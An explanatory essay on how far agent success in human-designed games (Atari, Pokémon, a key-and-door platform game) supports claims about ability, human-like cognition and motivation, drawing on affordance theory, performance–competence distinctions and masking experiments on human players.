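# What agent success on environments built for humans does and does not show

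## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers often measure artificial intelligence by placing a program in an environment built for humans, such as a video game, a puzzle, a website or a desktop application. In this field, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Agents now complete many such tasks, and people readily describe their success in human terms, saying that the agent worked out the puzzle or wanted to reach the exit. How well a success supports such descriptions depends partly on how much help the designers had already built into the environment.

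A small platform game that Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* illustrates the difficulty. The player moves a figure along ledges and up ladders, on a screen that also contains a key, a door, some spikes and an angry pink creature. The game restarts if the figure touches the creature, lands on the spikes or falls below the lowest ledge, and it ends when the figure reaches the door after taking the key. The researchers told players to use the arrow keys and to finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal. Even so, a newcomer can see at a glance that the key opens the door and that the spikes hurt.

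The rules of this game do not require any of those pictures. The program checks only whether the figure has visited one spot before another, and restarts the game if the figure reaches certain other spots. The designers revealed the order by drawing a key on the first spot and a door on the second.

Games for sale usually supply more than this. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a human game as one that humans designed for humans, and adapts 100 popular phone and computer games into tests for AI. Every adapted game had to have a score that rises as the player makes progress, several levels of increasing difficulty, and enough lives for a player to learn from failure. The researchers wanted these features so that they could score and compare the games, but the features also guide the player. The team kept only games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating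 above 4.5 out of 5, which also favors games that guide players, since few people give high ratings to a game they cannot learn.

An *environment built for humans* is a game, puzzle, website or program that people designed for other people to use. Its *designer structure* is the set of cues, goals, rewards and steps in difficulty that the designer builds in and that can guide any player, human or not. A *human prior* is knowledge that a person brings to a task. Dubey and colleagues mention specific priors, such as that people climb ladders, and more general ones, such as that objects fall, that things that look alike behave alike, and that something that stands out from its background is worth investigating. Some priors come from games themselves, such as that a game has a goal or that moving up and to the right usually means progress.

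An environment's structure and a player's priors together help the player succeed, in proportions that vary. For example, points given after each small step help any learner that can register a number, but a drawing of a key helps only a player who knows what keys are for.

### Affordances

The ladder needs one more term, *affordance*, a noun the perceptual psychologist James J. Gibson coined for what an environment offers an animal, whether for good or ill. In *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson explains that an affordance is relative to the animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knee height differs from an adult's. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. Yet an affordance does not depend on anyone noticing or needing it. For a person who writes letters in a place with a postal service, a postbox affords posting a letter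 even on days when that person has nothing to post.

Gibson also remarked that people have altered their surroundings to change the affordances, for example by building stairways on steep slopes, and that in making life easier for themselves they made it harder for most other animals. Games and software take this much further, because designers choose almost everything in them based on what they think human users will find usable.

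Donald Norman brought the word *affordance* into design but found that he needed a different idea. A computer with a mouse affords clicking on every pixel of the screen, so the real affordance is of little interest to a designer. Norman (1999) argues in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* that the *perceived affordance* is what matters, meaning whether the user sees that clicking in a particular place would do something useful. He attributes much of what happens on a screen to convention rather than to affordances. People know how to use a scroll bar because they have learned to, and a companion essay, *Affordances and Design*, describes early programs in which dragging the bar down also moved the text down, the reverse of the later convention.

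McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, point out that Norman adjusted Gibson's meaning and first used the term ambiguously. Some of that ambiguity remains in the 1999 essay, where Norman calls on-screen displays perceived affordances in one passage and denies in another that a suggestive picture is an affordance of any kind. In the simplest usage, an affordance is an action that a thing makes possible for a user, and a perceived affordance is an action that the user believes is possible.

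In the platform game, the ladder affords climbing because the program moves the figure upward when the player presses the up key there. The drawn rungs let a person perceive this in advance. If a programmer repaints the ladder as a plain block without changing the rule, the affordance remains, but the player has to discover it. Dubey and colleagues used this kind of repainting to measure how much people depend on what they recognise.

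### How games became a yardstick

Games appealed to AI researchers partly because other people had made them. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted tests that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent problems met in practice, and made by an independent party so that experimenters could not bias them. They chose games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and wrote software that turns each game into a learning problem by treating changes in the score as reward. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) presented a single learning method that could be applied to 49 of these games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) lists that much-publicised result among the platform's successes. By 2025 developers were trying language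 models on Pokémon and other well-known games. Several tests from 2026 use games that a model is unlikely to have seen in training, including the wordless puzzles in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) and the purpose-built levels in *OmniGameArena* (2026).

An environment can be independent of the experimenter and still be designed for humans. Mnih and colleagues describe the Atari games as "designed to be difficult and engaging for human players". A games company of the 1970s had no stake in any learning algorithm, but it had good reason to make its games easy for people to understand. Ying and colleagues treat design for humans as an advantage because they want to measure human-like general intelligence. They think the right sample for that purpose is the games people would invent and enjoy, which are a small subset of all the games a computer could run.

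### Three claims that success may seem to support

When an agent does well in such a game, an observer may draw any of these conclusions:

- The ability claim: the agent can do the task.
- The cognition claim: the agent does the task by human-like cognition, for example by recognising objects and planning a route around them.
- The motivation claim: human-like motives, such as curiosity or a wish to win, move the agent.

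The Atari game Breakout shows how easily these claims can be confused. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The agent of Mnih and colleagues learned to dig a tunnel around the side of the wall, after which the ball bounced behind it and destroyed many bricks unaided. The score supports the ability claim for this game. Saying that the agent also understood what a wall is would be making the cognition claim, and saying that it wanted to get behind the wall would be making the motivation claim. An agent that had only learned which paddle movements tend to come before points could have produced the same score.

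An agent can have ability without human-like cognition. Bellemare and colleagues also tested a planning program that used the game's own software as a simulator. Before each move, it ran many possible futures, explored the promising ones more, and then picked the best. In the game Asterix, it averaged 290,700 points, while a human beginner averaged 620. People don't play by running copies of the game, so the score isn't evidence of how they think.

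Writers on the subject do not always distinguish claims about what a system can do from claims about how it does it. Ying and colleagues hold that to excel across human games is "to exhibit the core tenets of human-like general intelligence", because games are small-scale versions of real activities and together require nearly every human skill. If "human-like" refers to the range of things a system can do, this is a broad ability claim and their argument for it is reasonable. If it refers to how the system does them, a high score is not enough to support the claim.

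It is even easier to read motives into an agent's play. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the language of motivation when it describes an agent choosing its target from its "own intrinsic drive" and from cues around it, though the test itself counts actions. The reward can also differ from the point of the game. In Atari Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that a policy that did nothing got the best result among their learning agents and simple baselines, because an agent that never really plays loses no points. Getting the best result therefore didn't require liking tennis or wanting to win.

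### Two kinds of agent

A *reinforcement-learning agent* learns by trial and error to collect reward, and it may begin with no human knowledge of the game whatever. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues is the standard example. It received the last four frames of the screen, shrunk and drained of colour, and estimated for each available action the total future reward that would follow if it played as well as possible afterwards:

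Q(s, a) = the greatest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, the r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count less. In this work γ was 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. At first the agent acted at random. After each move it could compare its estimate with the reward it received plus its highest estimate for the next situation, and training on a large store of such moves gradually shrank the gap. As the estimates improved, the agent chose the highest-valued action more often.

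Mnih and colleagues list the prior knowledge they supplied: that the input consists of images, the game's score, the number of actions (but not what each one does), and the number of lives left. A key or a ladder would have meant nothing to the agent at the outset. But the score belongs to the designer structure, and it gave the agent continual feedback on how well it was doing. Starting from so little also required long training. The agent trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, whereas the professional games tester who served as the human comparison had about two hours of practice.

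A *language-model agent*, by contrast, runs on a model that developers first trained on very large amounts of human text, often with images, and that text includes guides to many games. The model needs a *harness*, the software that supplies its observations, memory and tools and carries out its actions. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Pokémon runs in which the harness supplied information from the game's memory as well as the screen. The model also had standing instructions that named the game, gave the goal of beating it, offered some general tips and told it to explore, so its exploration in those runs is poor evidence of curiosity.

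Pokémon Red shows how much such a model may already have absorbed. Guards block the way into Saffron City, and the player has to discover that they will stand aside for a drink. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 could give the solution without playing, down to the vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. When they quizzed leading models on how to progress through several Pokémon games, the models were nearly perfect on the official games but got less than 30% of the steps right for two obscure games made by fans. On the first frame of Pokémon Red, the team's own agent set itself the subgoal of walking out of town to trigger a particular scene, which nothing on the screen could have suggested. Screenshots alone may be enough to bring out such knowledge. *OmniGameArena* found that a model could recognise the games in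 existing tests from pictures and describe their rules.

The same success therefore raises different doubts depending on the kind of agent. If a reinforcement-learning agent began from nothing, any resemblance to human play must come from the learning method and the environment, and the score is the obvious place to look for hidden help. With a language-model agent, the resemblance may come from human writing. Some of what it learned from that writing is knowledge any newcomer would share, such as that keys open doors, and an agent that uses this is at least drawing on the same information as a person. But an agent that knows about the thirsty guards in advance has information a human newcomer would have to discover, and the game was supposed to test that discovery.

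Prior knowledge of a game does not guarantee good play. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test built on adventure games, asked two models ten questions about particular moments in the games. GPT-4o showed signs of prior knowledge, mixed with invention, on three questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on none, yet Claude played better. Ten questions are too few to settle much, but in one case GPT-4o showed that it knew about a situation and then failed to carry out the action in the game. Prior beliefs can also make play worse. In the Pokémon Red trials of *Orak* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini kept walking downward even when it got nowhere, apparently because it was mistaken about where the exit was.

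## What follows from success, in theory

People who see human-like thinking in an agent's success usually argue that a person needs some ability, such as planning, to complete the task, so an agent that completes it must have that ability too.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the first premise is about people and the conclusion is about a program. The argument would hold if every possible solver needed the ability, but facts about people can't establish that. For example, a person needs unusual concentration to multiply two six-digit numbers in their head, but a pocket calculator gets the same answer without any.

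Inferring other abilities from success at one task usually works for people, because human abilities tend to occur together. The blog post *Performance and Competence* describes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's longstanding point that when a person does something intellectually demanding, others can fairly assume that the person can do many other demanding things, but they can't assume the same of a machine. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparisons* gives the example of a driver who notices pedestrians and can also read the street signs around them. There is no reason to expect a program trained only to tell pedestrians from signs to read the signs too.

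People also seem to be good at judging one another's competence. Mercier (2026) found that participants could accurately predict another person's performance in arithmetic, and describes evidence that people infer competence from task difficulty and past accuracy in a way that roughly follows probability theory. But to judge a machine the same way, an observer needs to know how difficult the task is for machines, which may be very different from how difficult it is for people.

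Establishing what a task requires is hard, even when the task is tiny. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a study in which nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same. People find this trivial, but the networks did little better than chance. The researchers concluded that networks of this type, in which signals travel only forward from input to output, are fundamentally unable to learn such relations well. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later distinguished the mechanisms that are sufficient for a visual reasoning task from those that are necessary. They found that feedback, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones, might not be necessary after all.

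### The case for testing on all human games

Success in one game is weak evidence of general ability, but the evidence gets stronger with more games. Ying and colleagues take this to its limit by proposing to test machines on a sample of all the games that people could create and others could enjoy, including games nobody has invented yet. They would weight each game by how likely people are to make and spread it, and give the machine no more practice than a typical human player gets.

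Many animals learn by playing, and Ying and colleagues hold that people design games and pass them on to prepare for the varied challenges of life. If games do rehearse real activities, a system that could learn any game as quickly as a person would have the skills people need.

Including games that haven't been invented yet is important because a programmer can't exploit their peculiarities in advance, as they could with chess. A *shortcut* is a pattern that gives right answers in the tested setting but is not the skill the designer meant to test. If an agent kept up with people on new games of every kind, with no extra practice, it would be hard to keep calling its method a shortcut.

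Only a small part of the proposed test exists so far. The first 100 games all use a keyboard and last two minutes, and memory alone is not the main demand in any of them. Ying and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and the models they tested still scored far below people on most of the games.

A second difficulty is that popular games tend to guide their players with visible goals, prompt feedback and a gentle start. An agent that depended on those features could succeed at every game in the collection and still fail in environments that lack them. Adding more games of this kind would not reveal the dependence, because they would share the same features.

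Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a test with no such human slant in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer could run:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. Every extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. Ying and colleagues object that most of the weight would fall on games that people would never build or enjoy. Few of the environments would contain cues meant for people, so success under this measure could not depend on such cues. But success would also be little evidence of how the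 agent would cope with human life.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet criticised measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new task differs from what it has encountered. To compare systems with people, he wanted tasks that draw only on a short list of basic human priors, such as the idea of an object and the ability to count.

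On this view, Ying and colleagues' comparison controls for playing time but not for prior experience. Players and models each had two minutes of game time, but the people also had decades of ordinary life to draw on, and the language models had been trained on an enormous quantity of human writing. Ying and colleagues leave open how to measure human and machine resources on the same scale.

### Simon's ant

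An environment can make its occupant look clever. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the computer scientist Herbert Simon imagines an ant walking home across a beach, climbing steep slopes at an angle and detouring around pebbles. A friend shown an unlabelled sketch of the path might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or a student's search for a proof in geometry.

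In Simon's example, an ant's path across a beach is complicated because the beach is complicated. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with obstacles as it reaches them. Simon suggests that an ant-sized machine with a few simple rules, such as going around anything it can't climb, might behave much like the ant.

Simon then applied the same hypothesis to people, but only to their thinking, and he counted the contents of a person's memory as part of the environment. In his view, the better a thinker adapts to a problem, the more the thinker's behavior reflects the problem, and it reveals only a few of the thinker's limits.

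If Simon is right, a tester learns least about how a player thinks from a perfect score. Two players who always make the best move look alike, even if they choose their moves in different ways. Their mistakes, hesitations and wasted moves are more likely to reveal their methods.

Games make the problem worse than it is on Simon's beach, because a designer arranges a game's levels to bring players to the exit, while nobody arranged the beach to bring ants home. A player that heads for whatever stands out and repeats whatever raises the score may get a long way through a well-made game, and its route would look purposeful even though much of the purpose came from the designer.

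Simon counted the knowledge in a person's memory as part of their environment. By the same reasoning, everything a language model absorbed from human text belongs to its environment, so play that looks intelligent may largely reflect that text. Because the argument applies equally to people, it gives no reason to discount stored knowledge only in machines.

Weizenbaum (1975) rejected the hypothesis, quoting it as a clear case of science deliberately distorting reality and then taking the distortion for a complete account. Simon, however, presented it as an empirical claim, to be tested by checking whether simple rules reproduce the behavior. The path alone cannot show whether the ant is simple or clever.

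People also depend on their environment. *Models of Environment* (2016) notes that the ant became a classic example for supporters of the extended mind, the view that thinking can include parts of a person's surroundings. People rely on structure that designers built in whenever they follow a lit doorway or a row of coins. An agent that does the same may still be playing as a person would, and an investigator has to find out which parts of the structure it uses and how.

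### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish *performance*, what a system does on a given occasion, from *competence*, its underlying ability. Firestone traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows how to conjugate the verb. Performance can also overstate competence, as when a student passes an exam by cheating.

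Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines should take as much care as those who study infants or animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but this is because their hands are clumsy. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, which shows that they know something about gravity. A better test can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky to test whether chimpanzees lacked language only because of their vocal tract. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

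Firestone collects three ways of making such comparisons fairer, each with an example from machine vision:

- Give the machine a human limitation. Small changes to a picture of a cat, invisible to people, can make a network label it a dog. When researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them began to look doglike to people too.
- Give people a machine's limitation. Some networks label certain meaningless patterns with names such as "crossword puzzle", which seems bizarre until one remembers that they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
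- Fit the task to each participant. People recognise a cropped picture well until the crop becomes too small, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually instead, but they showed the same sudden failure once researchers chose crops that suited the networks.

The same care applies to games. Programs that beat expert players sometimes use strategies that the experts find nearly senseless. Firestone points out that these programs may see the whole map at all times and react faster than any person could, and that their play might look more human in a more equal contest.

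These studies weaken the case that particular oddities reveal deep differences. They give less support to the claim that the systems are like people, because a system can agree with people more often than chance without agreeing often, and it can give the same label as a person for different reasons.

### When failure misleads

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that completing one test does not establish a capacity, and that failing it does not prove the capacity absent. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe that researchers readily apply the point about success to language models but hardly ever apply the point about failure. They suspect this is because researchers reasonably want to avoid reading too much into machines.

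*Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing ability. The model may instead have failed because the test also demanded something unrelated to that ability. For example, a researcher can test whether a model tracks grammar by asking it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by checking which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, apparently because answering questions about grammar is a separate skill.

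Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

A model may also be allowed too few processing steps to solve a problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the researcher allows. It had to decide what was too big in a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars. It favored "jars" after a few repetitions but settled on the right answer, "glow sticks", after more.

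One could explain away every failure like this. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions: the extra demand must really lower performance, and it must be separate from the ability under test. The second condition can be hard to apply. Some models that solve letter puzzles based on the normal alphabet do worse when the alphabet is shuffled. Critics took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy, while defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do badly. The defence succeeds only if keeping track of positions is a side task rather than part of the reasoning.

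The best way to test such an excuse is to remove the alleged obstacle and run the test again. Ying and colleagues did something close to this to check whether slow reactions explained their models' poor results. They looked separately at games with little time pressure and found much the same gap between models and people.

The standard of comparison can also be unfair. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses *anthropofabulation*, the habit of judging other creatures and machines against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that critics may expect near-perfect accuracy from a network while dismissing human errors as slips. In a game, observers are more likely to excuse a person than an agent for walking into the same wall three times.

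Finally, Millière and Rathkopf warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a system isn't really competent if its method differs from the human one. A network that has learned a general procedure for adding is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas a table of memorised sums is not, because it fails on any sum outside the table. Such a network would fully support the ability claim but provide no support for the cognition claim.

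### The level at which two solvers are alike

The claim that an agent solves a problem "as a person does" is ambiguous without a specified level of description. The usual scheme comes from the vision scientist David Marr. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four levels, but the version in general use has three: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical mechanism that runs the algorithm. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of course notes, illustrates these levels with a cash register, and the platform game from the study by Dubey and colleagues fits the same scheme.

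| Level | Cash register | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Addition, with its rules | Visit the key's spot, then the door's, and avoid the hazards |
| Algorithm | Add the last digits first and carry | Recognise the key and plan a route, or replay a memorised series of moves |
| Mechanism | Wires and transistors | A brain, or computer chips |

A high score shows that two players are alike at the level of the problem, at least in the situations tested. Hardly anyone claims they are alike at the level of the mechanism, which can vary without affecting the algorithm. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a procedure that two different computers could run, or that a person could carry out by sorting index cards. Millière and Rathkopf add that if a definition of an ability included its physical basis, silicon machines would lack the ability by definition and there would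 be nothing left to investigate.

The cognition claim therefore concerns the algorithm, the level at which behavior is hardest to interpret. The same problem arises with people. Some psychologists had argued from human behavior that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) contends that much of this evidence is no longer persuasive, because neural networks now behave in similar ways. This similarity shows that the human behavior is compatible with more than one algorithm.

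According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), neural networks make it hard to say where the algorithm ends and the mechanism begins. An investigator also has to choose how finely to describe an algorithm. "Plans a route to the door" may fit both a person and a program, while a description of every step would probably differ even between two people. A useful claim that two solvers work alike therefore specifies which features of their methods they share.

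### Rating what a game demands

A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. It can be valid for one group but not for another. An arithmetic exam written in French measures arithmetic in French children, but it mainly measures French in most English children. Similarly, equal scores in a game may reflect planning in people but something else in an agent.

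To infer skills from game scores, researchers need to decide which skills each game calls for, and they usually ask experts. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten games played by language models, including chess, poker and a word-association game. Fifteen AI researchers with an interest in games rated the games they knew on a scale of 0 to 5 for each of six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. For planning, 0 meant that a player could choose a good move without thinking ahead, and 5 meant that the player who looks further ahead wins.

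The average ratings are about what one would expect. Chess got 4.93 for planning and 0.13 for language, while word association got 1.22 and 4.56. The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.745 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was much lower for some games, falling to 0.34 for Dark Hex, a board game with hidden pieces that only four of the experts rated.

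Plomecka and colleagues then combine these ratings with the models' results. In simplified form, a model's score for a skill is:

skill score = average over games of (winning margin × the game's rating for that skill)

A model gets credit for planning when it wins games that experts think require a lot of planning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating at one stage, but Opus 5 scored higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning because it won most of the board games. Sol won at poker and bargaining and scored higher on the social and language skills.

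This calculation assumes that success at a task shows the abilities the task is thought to demand. Plomecka and colleagues hold that a game's demands follow from its rules. The rules settle some things, such as whether a player can see the opponent's cards, but they rarely require a particular method. The experts gave Four in a Row 4.5 for planning, yet mathematicians solved the standard game decades ago and showed that the first player can always force a win. A program that moved first and looked up each move in a stored solution would win without looking ahead, and the formula would credit it with planning. Plomecka and colleagues describe the profiles as relative summaries that depend on expert judgment, not as absolute measurements of ability.

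Ying and colleagues also rated their games on seven skills. Three of the researchers scored every game separately, then discussed their disagreements. Their scale for learning how a game works depends on who is playing, because it puts a game near the bottom if its environment is "highly familiar". Yet they describe the demand levels as independent "from any player (human or machine)". Agreement between the raters shows that they share an understanding of how people play, but it cannot show that a machine has to play the same way.

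Ying and colleagues checked their rankings of seven models against rankings from other tests. The correlations ranged from 0.66 for learning how a game works to 0.90 for physical reasoning, where 1 would mean identical order. Their overall ranking also had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of model quality. They call these figures preliminary because they cover only seven models. Also, a model that is better at everything would rank high on all the tests. A planning score that predicted results on other planning tests well, and on physical reasoning tests less well, would be better evidence that the labels correspond to separate skills.

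### How much one success should count

Probability theory gives a way of expressing all this in numbers. Suppose an agent is either a human-like solver or a shortcut user. After a success, an observer should update the odds between the two as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a human-like solver succeeds ÷ chance that a shortcut user succeeds)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a human-like solver passes a certain game 95% of the time and a shortcut user passes it 90% of the time. A success multiplies the odds that the agent is a human-like solver by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which would move an observer from 50% to 51%. If the shortcut user passes only 10% of the time, the same success multiplies the odds by 9.5 and moves the observer from 50% to 90%.

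The agent's score is the same in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how well the rival would have done, which the score does not show.

It takes many successes on easy games to match the evidence from one success on a hard game. About 42 successes at 1.06 each would be worth as much as one at 9.5, and only if each success were independent of the others. If a single shortcut works in all 42 games, perhaps because it relies on features that all human games share, the 42 successes are worth little more than one. This is the best reason to want varied and unfamiliar games, since each new kind of game is another chance for a shortcut to fail.

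A faulty interface can make failures much weaker evidence without making successes any less informative. In the game where shortcut users pass 10% of the time, a failure normally divides the odds that the solver is human-like by 18. Suppose that a faulty interface ruins half of all attempts, whoever makes them. A failure now divides the odds by less than 2. A success still multiplies them by 9.5, because the fault halves the chance of passing for both kinds of solver.

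A test that can distinguish between explanations of an agent's success therefore needs a specific rival explanation, and a situation where an agent that fits it would probably fail but a human-like solver would pass. The tester also has to check that nothing irrelevant, such as the controls or a time limit, stops a capable agent from passing. It helps to record errors, wasted moves and hesitations along with the final result, because two solvers with the same score may differ in these.

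In the platform game, for example, an agent might have memorised a series of moves. A tester could check for this by moving the door to a different ledge and changing nothing else. A player who recognises doors would still reach it, but an agent replaying old moves would end up on an empty ledge. An agent that reached the new door could still be heading for the brightest object on the screen, so the tester would also need to add something brighter than the door.

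## Removing human knowledge from a game: experiments on people

Researchers can also change a game to find out what human players rely on. Dubey and colleagues measured how much players depend on their priors by redrawing their key-and-door platform game several times. Each version hid a different kind of familiar information but kept the same rules, reward and shortest route to the door. This is called a *masking experiment*, or ablation. If people take longer to finish a redrawn version, the missing information is the likely reason.

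For each version, the researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person could take part only once, so they couldn't carry over what they had learned from one version to another. Players had up to 30 minutes and earned $1 for finishing. The researchers recorded how long each player took, how often the figure died and how many different game states the player visited, a rough measure of how much the player wandered.

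The table gives the averages from the easiest version to the hardest. Three versions (gravity, arrow keys and ladders) changed how the game works instead of how it looks.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Gravity turned sideways | about 3 | above original | above original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | above original | above original |
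| Ladders harder to climb | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meaning masked | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances masked | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meaning reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Visual similarity removed | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual knowledge masked | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

### What each version hid

To hide what the objects meant, the researchers replaced the key, the door, the spikes, the creature and the ladders with plain blocks of color. The blocks still stood out from the background, and players could guess which ones were ladders because those blocks connected the platforms. Even so, people took more than twice as long as in the original game.

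In the version with reversed meaning, coins and ice creams replaced the creature and the spikes, fire replaced the ladders, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. People took significantly longer on this version than on the one with plain blocks, which suggests that familiar pictures help only if the designer has drawn them to match the rules. Players may touch or avoid a block they know nothing about, but they are likely to walk into an ice cream and die.

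The researchers then covered every space on the platforms with a colored block. Most of these blocks did nothing, and the real objects looked the same as in the version that masked their meaning. Players could no longer pick out the few places worth visiting, and the average time rose to 7.7 minutes.

To mask affordances, the researchers left the key, the door and the dangers visible but filled the empty space with textures that resembled the platforms and ladders. Players could see where they wanted to go but not where they could stand or climb. This slowed them down about as much as masking meaning did.

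Players of that version could still learn from experience. Once they found a texture that would hold the figure's weight, they could look for the same texture elsewhere. The next version prevented this by giving every platform and ladder its own texture. In the version with masked affordances, players climbed slowly toward the door at the top of the screen at first, then sped up once they knew what the textures meant. In the version without visual similarity, they stayed slow to the end because nothing they learned about one platform helped them with the next.

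When the researchers masked all of this knowledge at once, the players' paths looked almost random. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment to $2.25, and many participants said they could solve the game only by memorising it. The researchers also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, which they found extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

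The changes to the controls and the physics slowed players less. In the ladder version, players had to press the up key and then alternate between right and left, so some of their extra time may come from the extra key presses. Rotating the whole picture by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, and reversing the arrow keys each raised the average time to about three minutes.

### How players worked out the goal

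Players had to work out the goal themselves. In the original game, nearly all of them reached the key before the door. When meaning was masked, only 42 of 120 did.

This result helps explain why masking the meaning of objects slowed people down. The plain blocks made the dangers harder to spot and hid the order of the steps. A player who reaches an unmarked door without the key sees nothing happen and has no reason to think the same spot will matter later.

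Players also took longer to get from the key to the door when meaning was masked. Dubey and colleagues measured this as a share of each player's total time, so slower play alone doesn't explain the difference. A player who has the key in the original game knows where to go next, but in the masked version the key is a colored block, and the player learns little from touching it.

The experiments also bear on players' motives. Players of the original game seemed to want to reach the door, but they had never seen it before and had no interest of their own in it. They took the goal from the designer's picture of it.

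### The same changes and a learning agent

Redrawing a game can also clutter the screen, for example with colored decoys, and people might slow down for that reason alone. To check this, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions to a reinforcement-learning agent that had no knowledge of keys or ladders to lose. If the agent slowed down too, visual clutter could explain the human results.

The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so the researchers used a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess and the only reward comes at the end. A standard learning method did not come close to finishing this game in 10 million steps, so they used an agent that also received a curiosity reward for reaching situations it predicted badly.

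Forty people played the original small game, and 40 played a version that the researchers had redrawn to remove meaning and affordances. People averaged about 3,000 actions to solve the original and about 6,500 to solve the redrawn version. The agent needed about 4 million actions for each.

The researchers then masked each kind of knowledge separately in the small game. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances had no significant effect on the agent. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of an image. Such a network treats two identical ladders alike even before training, so the agent started with one useful assumption built in.

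The agent reached the princess in the original small game, just as people did, but it learned just as quickly when the goal and ladders no longer looked like a goal and ladders. Recognising them therefore cannot have been important to its success, even though a recording of its final route might suggest that it had recognised them. Its score supports the ability claim for this game but not the cognition claim.

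Some caution is necessary because each of the agent's averages comes from only five training runs, which can easily miss a moderate difference. The averages also include only runs that succeeded, so they would not show whether masking made more runs fail altogether. The separate tests of each kind of knowledge used the large game for people and the small one for the agent. People and the agent played the same game only in the comparison with 40 people per version, and its result agrees with the others.

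The result also applies only to agents that start with no prior knowledge. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a model trained on images and text made by people chose which past experiences a learning agent should study. The agent learned more slowly when the researchers disguised the objects in the pictures shown to that model.

In the original version of the small game, the agent needed over 1,300 times as many actions as people did. After the redrawing, it still needed about 600 times as many, so knowledge of what things look like accounts for only a small part of the human advantage here. People playing the redrawn game could still use what they knew about falling, arrow keys and games in general. *Human Learning in Atari*, a 2017 study of people playing Atari games, points out that people also start with a working visual system, while an agent of this type has to learn to see.

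### How far to trust the ranking

Dubey and colleagues rank the kinds of knowledge by how much removing each one hurt players' performance. They rank highest the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the idea that similar things behave alike. Meaning and affordances come next, and knowledge of how to operate particular objects, such as using keys to open doors, comes last.

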